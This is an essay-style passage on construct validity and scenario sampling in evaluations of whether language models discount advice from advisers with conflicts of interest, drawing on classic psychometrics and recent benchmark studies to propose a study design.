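The matched pairs test transfer more closely, because the probabilities and the value of the work are the same in both scenarios of a pair. In one scenario, the model can learn about a partner from how it divides the work. For instance, it can reserve the shipping routes recommended by two advisers or rely on just one. Reserving both costs slightly less at first (1.837 against 1.860), but reveals only whether at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether he was right, which lowers the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. In the other scenario, the model can buy the same kind of information openly, as an audit.

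Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8 27B both bought the audit in all seven pairs, but Claude chose the informative way of working in none of them and Qwen in one. On a benchmark made up only of audits, both models would have scored as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol.

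## What would show that a trait seen in a few scenarios is a general capacity?

Claude Sonnet 5's perfect record on audits would have been a poor guide to how it learns about partners in general. Psychologists have long faced the same problem when they use scores on a few questions to infer something nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. Two papers from the 1950s still supply most of the tools for judging when that inference is justified.

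### What does a score measure?

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain how to defend the claim that a test measures an unobserved attribute, which they call a construct. Their method applies when no single outcome or set of questions fully defines the attribute. This is true of motivational vigilance, since even the rational model is an incomplete standard for it.

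Their main example is an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat after they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweating needs no further evidence. Someone who says that X measures proneness to anxiety has to consider other explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition and ambitious students sweat when they fail. If so, X should be related to students' career aims, and a threat to their money should give different results from a threat to their grades. In the example, X correlates at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, and hardly at all with career aims or social class, so anxiety is the better explanation.

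GPT-4o's correlation of 0.911 with the rational model, like X's correlation with sweating, has more than one possible explanation. Vigilance is one, but other tendencies could also produce it. A generally suspicious model would give every recommendation a low rating. An agreeable model would agree with any advisor. A model might also give a lower rating to any offer that appears near a large sum of money. The table shows how each tendency would change the model's belief if one detail of the referral story changed. The advisor is a stranger in every case.

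| Change to the story | Reads motives | Suspects everyone | Agrees with everyone | Reacts to sums of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His bonus for recommending the card rises from $0 to $1,000 | Falls | None | None | Falls |
| Instead of nothing, he earns whatever the listener gains from the card she takes | Rises | None | None | Falls |
| He mentions that he won $1,000 in a raffle | None | None | None | Falls |
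| The listener sees which card he chose for himself instead of hearing his paid recommendation | Rises | None | None | None |

General suspicion can't explain a correlation like GPT-4o's, because a model that suspected everyone equally would not lower its ratings as the bonus grew. But it can explain a good score on a test where every advisor is harmful, just as agreeableness can explain a good score on a test where every advisor is helpful.

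The table has no column for reading skill because it would affect every row. A model that loses track of a long message will miss the bonus, the raffle and the shared payoff. Researchers can measure reading skill by asking about a detail in the same text that is unrelated to motives, such as the card's annual fee. If models that find the fee also give less weight to paid advice, and the connection disappears among models that read equally well, the vigilance test mostly measured reading skill.

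Cronbach and Meehl also accept that a measure can become more trusted than the standard that first justified it. People first judged thermometers by their own sense of hot and cold, but thermometer readings turned out to be more regular. For example, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. People now use the thermometer to correct their impressions. The rational model has begun a similar shift, but its record is much shorter, so when a language model disagrees with it, the rational model could still be wrong.

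### Agreement across methods, differences between traits

Every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, and the scores reflect both. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, therefore propose measuring several traits, each by several methods, and correlating all the results with one another. They look for four things:

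1. Measurements of the same trait by different methods correlate clearly above zero.
2. Those correlations are higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods.
3. They are also higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits are related to one another in the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses.

Meeting the first requirement is evidence of convergent validity, and meeting the other three is evidence of discriminant validity. Suppose researchers measure vigilance and general suspicion in thirty language models, using both ratings and purchases. If vigilance in ratings correlates at 0.55 with vigilance in purchases, at 0.35 with suspicion in ratings and at 0.15 with suspicion in purchases, the results support a separate trait of vigilance. If it correlates at 0.80 with suspicion in ratings, the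 ratings probably say more about how each model uses the scale. (These numbers are invented.)

A single method can mislead by making people's attitudes look consistent when another method finds little consistency, as in a study of attitudes to authority that Campbell and Fiske reanalyse. In interviews with 57 people, attitudes to fathers and to bosses correlated at .64, which looks like good evidence of a general attitude to authority. The researchers also used a checklist of descriptive traits, on which the same correlation was only .23. Attitudes to the boss measured by interview correlated at −.10 with attitudes to the boss measured by checklist.

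The three referral vignettes carry the same risk because they follow one plan and use one rating scale. High scores in all three would be agreement between similar measurements, which Campbell and Fiske regard as closer to reliability (getting the same result again) than to validity.

Tests can also fail to distinguish a trait from general ability. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test included subtests on remembering names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising mental states. The humour subtest correlated at .30 and .31 with the other two, but at .48 with a comprehension subtest from a test of general mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske conclude that the data completely fail to establish social intelligence as a separate dimension. If ratings of paid advice correlated more strongly with general reading scores than with decisions about other paid advice, it would be just as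 doubtful that vigilance is a separate trait.

This method is hard to apply to language models because the correlations run across models, and few models are independent. With seven models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant by the usual test, while with thirty the threshold is about 0.36. Models from one company also share training data and methods, so thirty models may amount to many fewer independent cases. If every model were equally good at judging motives, the correlations would be near zero because there would be no differences to correlate. Researchers therefore also need experiments that change the advisor's motives and measure how each model responds.

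Whether something counts as trait or method depends on the claim. Campbell and Fiske note that an unwanted response habit in one study may be the trait of interest in another. Having to find the payment in a long advertisement is a borderline case. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* updates the framework with statistical models of the underlying traits, and it lists ambiguous distinctions between trait and method among the problems that have limited the framework's use. Researchers can at least decide whether a demand like finding the payment counts as trait or method before they see the results.

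Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that even in human psychology, the validity of many popular measures is unknown because researchers rarely test it as Cronbach and Meehl recommended. Schimmack also argues that replicable results are uninformative without valid measures.

### Scenarios as a sample

Wu and colleagues ran most models 40 times on each vignette question. More runs make the average for those vignettes more precise, but they don't show how the models would respond to new vignettes, which a claim about advice in general must also cover.

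The psychologist Tal Yarkoni makes this argument about his own field in *The generalizability crisis*. Psychologists usually treat the people in an experiment as a random sample from a larger population, and allow for differences between them when calculating how uncertain a result is. Few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, although they clearly want to generalise over those too. Yarkoni argues that this omission can greatly inflate the rate of false positives and leads to sweeping verbal claims that have little to do with the statistics behind them.

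Suppose a researcher scores each run of a model from 0 to 1. The model's true average differs between scenarios with a standard deviation τ (tau), and individual runs within a scenario differ with a standard deviation σ (sigma). With k scenarios of n runs each, the standard error of the overall average is

SE = √(τ²/k + σ²/kn)

The 95% interval extends t × SE on either side of the average. The value of t falls from 4.303 with three scenarios to 2.045 with thirty, because more results give a better estimate of how much scenarios differ. The table assumes that τ and σ are both 0.3.

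| Design | Conversations | Standard error | t | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 scenarios, 40 runs each | 120 | 0.1754 | 4.303 | ±0.75 |
| 3 scenarios, 4,000 runs each | 12,000 | 0.1732 | 4.303 | ±0.75 |
| 30 scenarios, 40 runs each | 1,200 | 0.0555 | 2.045 | ±0.11 |
| 30 scenarios, 1 run each | 30 | 0.0775 | 2.045 | ±0.16 |

With three scenarios, an average of 0.7 would be compatible with a true average almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Running a hundred times as many conversations in those scenarios would barely narrow that range, because extra runs shrink only the second term under the square root. Thirty conversations, one in each of thirty scenarios, would be far more informative about the true average than 12,000 conversations in three scenarios.

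If the researcher ignored the differences between scenarios, the 120 conversations in the first row would give an interval of about ±0.05. That interval is correct for the average over those three scenarios, but it doesn't support a claim about how the model treats advice in general.

The interval depends on how much scenarios really differ. With τ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, three scenarios of 40 runs give ±0.27, which is wide but usable. Nobody has a good estimate of τ for motivational vigilance, but the advice tasks in *Under the Influence* give a rough idea of the problem. Harmful advice lowered success by 50.0 points in web navigation, 46.1 in online purchases and 25.9 in the code task. If these three were a random sample of tasks, the average fall would be about 41 points, with an interval from 9 to 73. Harmful advice would probably hurt performance in other tasks of this kind, but the size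 of the average fall would remain very uncertain.

A precise average across scenarios doesn't guarantee success in the next one. If scenario averages are roughly normally distributed with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.3, about one scenario in six falls below 0.4. Someone who wants an assistant to vet offers needs to know how often it scores that low, as well as its average.

The concern is older than Yarkoni's article. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* quotes Epstein, who doubted during an earlier crisis in social psychology that even replicable results would hold up under minor variations in the stimuli. Choosing the stimuli can also bias results toward what researchers hope to find. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* compares this choice to other flexible decisions that raise the rate of false positives,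 such as when to stop collecting data.

### Is a random sample of scenarios the right ideal?

One vignette is enough to show that GPT-4o sometimes rates a card lower when the advisor earns more. An experiment can also test a theory without estimating an average. If a theory predicts that a bonus lowers belief, one well-made vignette can contradict it, and researchers can find the theory's limits by testing the conditions where they most expect it to fail. For these purposes, three carefully chosen scenarios may be worth more than thirty arbitrary ones. But the claim that GPT-4o has a general capacity covers many situations, so the evidence for it has to include how the situations were chosen.

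There is also no list of all possible advice from which to draw a sample. Thirty scenarios by one author might share the author's habits of plot and phrasing, and the narrow interval would then apply only to that author's scenarios, not to advice in general. The formula can't account for this, because it estimates the differences between scenarios only from the ones in the sample. The problem is at least as serious with three scenarios, and it is a good reason to use many authors.

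Baggs and Anderson, in a commentary on Yarkoni's article, attribute the generalisation problem to the usual practice of presenting a stimulus and recording a response. They recommend perturbation experiments, in which the researcher disturbs an activity already under way and observes how it changes. To study trust in advisors, a researcher might have a model make twenty decisions with an advisor's help, then reveal that he has begun to earn a commission, and compare the model's decisions before and after. A sensible model would change how it used his advice without starting to distrust everything else. The results could still depend on the starting situation, so the researcher would need to test many of them.

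Testing many scenarios is easier with language models than with people. A person who judges a hundred stories gets bored or starts guessing what the experimenter wants. A model can judge each story in a new conversation, so most of the work is writing and checking the stories.

### Changing the test changes the trait

Experiments on personality show most clearly the risk of inferring behaviour from a model's ratings. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve chat models two standard questionnaires, one on broad personality traits such as agreeableness and one on self-control. They then tested the same models on tasks that psychologists have linked to those traits in people. One was a card game that rewards some risk-taking. Another measured how often a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma when it saw the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion.

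Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest models did somewhat better, with 68% of associations in the human direction for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only the Qwen result was significantly above chance.

These percentages are weaker evidence of inconsistency than they appear. Han and colleagues describe fitting the associations separately for each model, with variation coming from three system prompts, three temperatures and repeated runs. A model with a perfectly steady character would show no association, because its self-ratings would hardly change from run to run. A model might also behave consistently without following human patterns, such as the tendency of outgoing people to take more risks.

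Their other experiment avoids the first of these problems by deliberately changing the self-ratings. When the models were told to play an agreeable character, their self-reported agreeableness rose strongly under all three wordings of the instruction. The instruction had only a weak and inconsistent connection with how much they gave in to the user's opinion, although the connection was significant for at least one wording. Telling the models to play a self-controlled character raised their self-reported self-control but had no significant connection with their risk-taking.

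These results don't directly undermine trust scores, which are ratings of someone else, but they show that a sentence in the prompt can change a model's answers about a trait without much changing the matching behaviour. That is a reason to test the steering prompt on purchases as well as ratings. It also complicates testing agreeableness as a rival explanation by telling the model to play an agreeable character. If the instruction leaves vigilance unchanged, researchers would need to show that it made the model behave more agreeably before ruling out agreeableness.

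Behaviour can be just as specific to the test. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had eight models choose between baskets of prizes in a game first designed for people. The baskets' contents are hidden in a table, and a player can spend points to uncover its cells before choosing. One version of the game suggested a basket, and another let players uncover some cells for fewer points.

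Claude 3 Haiku resembled people in only one of these two versions. Cherep and colleagues compared how many cells models and people uncovered, using a statistic that is 0 when two distributions match and 1 when they do not overlap. For Claude 3 Haiku, the statistic was 0.19 in the experiment with suggested baskets, which was not significantly different from people, and 0.98 in the experiment with cheaper cells. Someone who ran only the first experiment could have concluded that Claude 3 Haiku gathers information much as people do.

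The scores in a version with a default basket are even more deceptive:

| | Points without a default | Points with a default |
|---|---|---|
| People | 160.91 | 174.92 |
| GPT-4o | 162.70 | 179.54 |
| o3-mini | 158.89 | 179.54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148.26 | 179.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 142.95 | 179.54 |

Choosing at random scores 150 points on average, so GPT-4o mini did worse than chance without a default. With one, it did as well as GPT-4o and slightly better than people. The four identical scores suggest that these models accepted the default every time. This worked well because the default was the basket with the most points before allowing for the value of each prize. But a test with only good defaults can't distinguish a model that chooses well from one that always accepts the default. Likewise, a test with only helpful advisors can't distinguish good judgment from agreeableness.

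### Small changes and familiar tests

Some of the best-known examples of this problem come from tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes. In a standard test, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the right answer is that she expects chocolate. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam would believe it was full of chocolate, although she could see the popcorn. Shapira and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, tested more models and tasks. They found some theory-of-mind ability, but it was not robust, and the models did poorly on examples designed so that shortcuts would fail.

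These results are too old to support claims about current models. GPT-5 has since been competitive with people in the strategic games that Sohail and colleagues used, although those games don't test the same thing as the transparent-bag story. If a current model got that story right, the result would be hard to interpret, because the story has been public since 2023. The model might have learned to reason about what Sam sees, or it might have memorised the answer.

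Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, is a particular problem for tests of vigilance because a model can pass by reproducing a general finding, without memorising individual answers. Oktar and colleagues published their credit-card study in 2024, reporting that people trust a recommendation less as the advisor's bonus grows. The training data of a model trained in 2026 may include both the vignettes and this finding. The model could then produce the expected pattern on the credit-card story and still miss the same conflict of interest in a message about roof repairs.

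Han and colleagues argue that contamination matters less for their study, because having read about a questionnaire doesn't teach a model to behave in line with the answers it gives. This is a good defence of a negative result, because familiarity with a test can easily inflate success but is a poor explanation of failure.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, with 29 experts coding them. About 43% reused data from an existing benchmark. Around 39% relied at least partly on convenience samples (items that were readily available), and 17% used random sampling. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Independent coders of the same papers agreed only moderately, so these figures are approximate.

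Convenience samples can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how well the model handles problems with larger numbers. The referral vignettes were similarly written to make the bonus impossible to overlook. By the review's standards, Wu and colleagues' study is still better than most. It defines the trait, compares models with people and includes a more realistic setting, which only 31% of the benchmarks did.

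### When the test is at fault

Rewording a test or adding surprises can also make it unfair. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests of the same construct fail to correlate, the result doesn't show whether one of the tests is faulty or the two measure different things. A model may rate paid advice sensibly in a vignette but badly in a sponsored video because it lacks a general capacity, because the video test is poor, or because the two situations call for different skills.

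Bean and colleagues recommend separately measuring the demands a test makes beyond the ability it is meant to measure. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed required a particular output format, which can itself be difficult for a model. Researchers can test the format on its own, allow retries and check any software that extracts the answers. For a vigilance test, they could ask the model who earns what in one conversation, and ask it to rate a card with obviously terrible terms in another. A model that fails either check has misread the story or misused the scale, so its rating of the paid advice is weak evidence of how it judges motives.

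If the model passes both and still gives the paid stranger's advice as much weight as the unpaid one's, that is evidence against vigilance. As with the steering prompt, drawing its attention to the payment might improve its answers. But a user who forwards a sales pitch and asks whether to sign up will not ask the control question first, so a capacity that needs such a reminder would not help her.

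Researchers who believe in the capacity can always blame a failure on something unusual about the scenario, just as doubters can always attribute a success to a shortcut. Cronbach and Meehl describe how psychologists keep trusting an established test despite some contrary evidence. If a child has an IQ of 135 and three teachers complain that he is stupid, psychologists look for what else affects his schoolwork or the teachers' opinions before they blame the test. No test of vigilance in language models is well enough established to justify that trust. The fairest course is to decide beforehand which control questions a model must pass, and to count every failure by a model that passes them.

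### A study that could support a general claim

A useful study would begin by stating which situations the claim covers. Cronbach and Meehl describe this as defining a universe of items and sampling from it systematically. Wu and colleagues offer a starting point in their proposals for future work, where they list motives other than money, including romantic and social ones, and informants that are groups and not individuals. The universe might be any situation in which someone recommends one of several options and may gain from the choice. Researchers could then proceed as follows:

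1. Sixty writers who have not read the referral vignettes each write one scenario. A random draw gives each writer a domain, such as hiring, travel or home repair, and a kind of motive. Twenty scenarios come from domains that the researchers hold back while they develop the prompts.
2. Each scenario has four versions with the same product and the same sales talk. The advisor earns nothing, earns a sum only if the listener takes the recommended option, earns in proportion to what the listener gains from any option, or has won the same sum in a raffle. None of these changes what the options are worth to the listener.
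3. In half of the conversations the advisor is a stranger, and in half a close friend. In half, the model received the advice itself, and in half it assists a user who did.
4. The model either rates the recommended option or chooses between the options with something at stake. Each answer comes from a new conversation, so the model can't compare versions or try to be consistent with an earlier rating.
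5. Every combination has ten runs, each with a different wording. The scenarios stay unpublished until the study ends.

This makes 320 conversations per scenario and 19,200 per model, a little over twice as many as Lerman and Dover ran for each of their models. To test for the rival traits, the study would also include reading questions about details unrelated to motives, recommendations from people with nothing to gain, and user opinions that the model has good reason to reject.

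The main result for each scenario would be the rating under the shared payoff minus the rating when the advisor earns money only from the recommended option. This difference should be positive if the model responds to the advisor's motives and near zero if it reacts to any payment. Ratings with the raffle should match those in the unpaid version. The model should also choose the recommended option more often under the shared payoff.

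If these differences varied as much as the scores in the earlier illustration, the interval would be about ±0.10 for the forty ordinary scenarios and about ±0.15 for the twenty held-back ones, where 1 is the full range of the ratings. Scenarios from the same domain may resemble each other, which would widen the intervals, so most should come from different domains.

The researchers would publish their predictions and analysis plan before testing any model. They might commit to claiming a general capacity only if the whole interval for the held-back scenarios lies above a stated minimum, in both roles and for both ratings and choices. They should also report how many scenarios show a difference in the wrong direction, because a good average could hide a domain where the model trusts the wrong people. If the ratings met this standard but the choices did not, the result would support a claim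 about ratings alone. Publishing the scenarios afterwards would let others check the work, but later models could be trained on them, so each new generation would need new scenarios from new writers.
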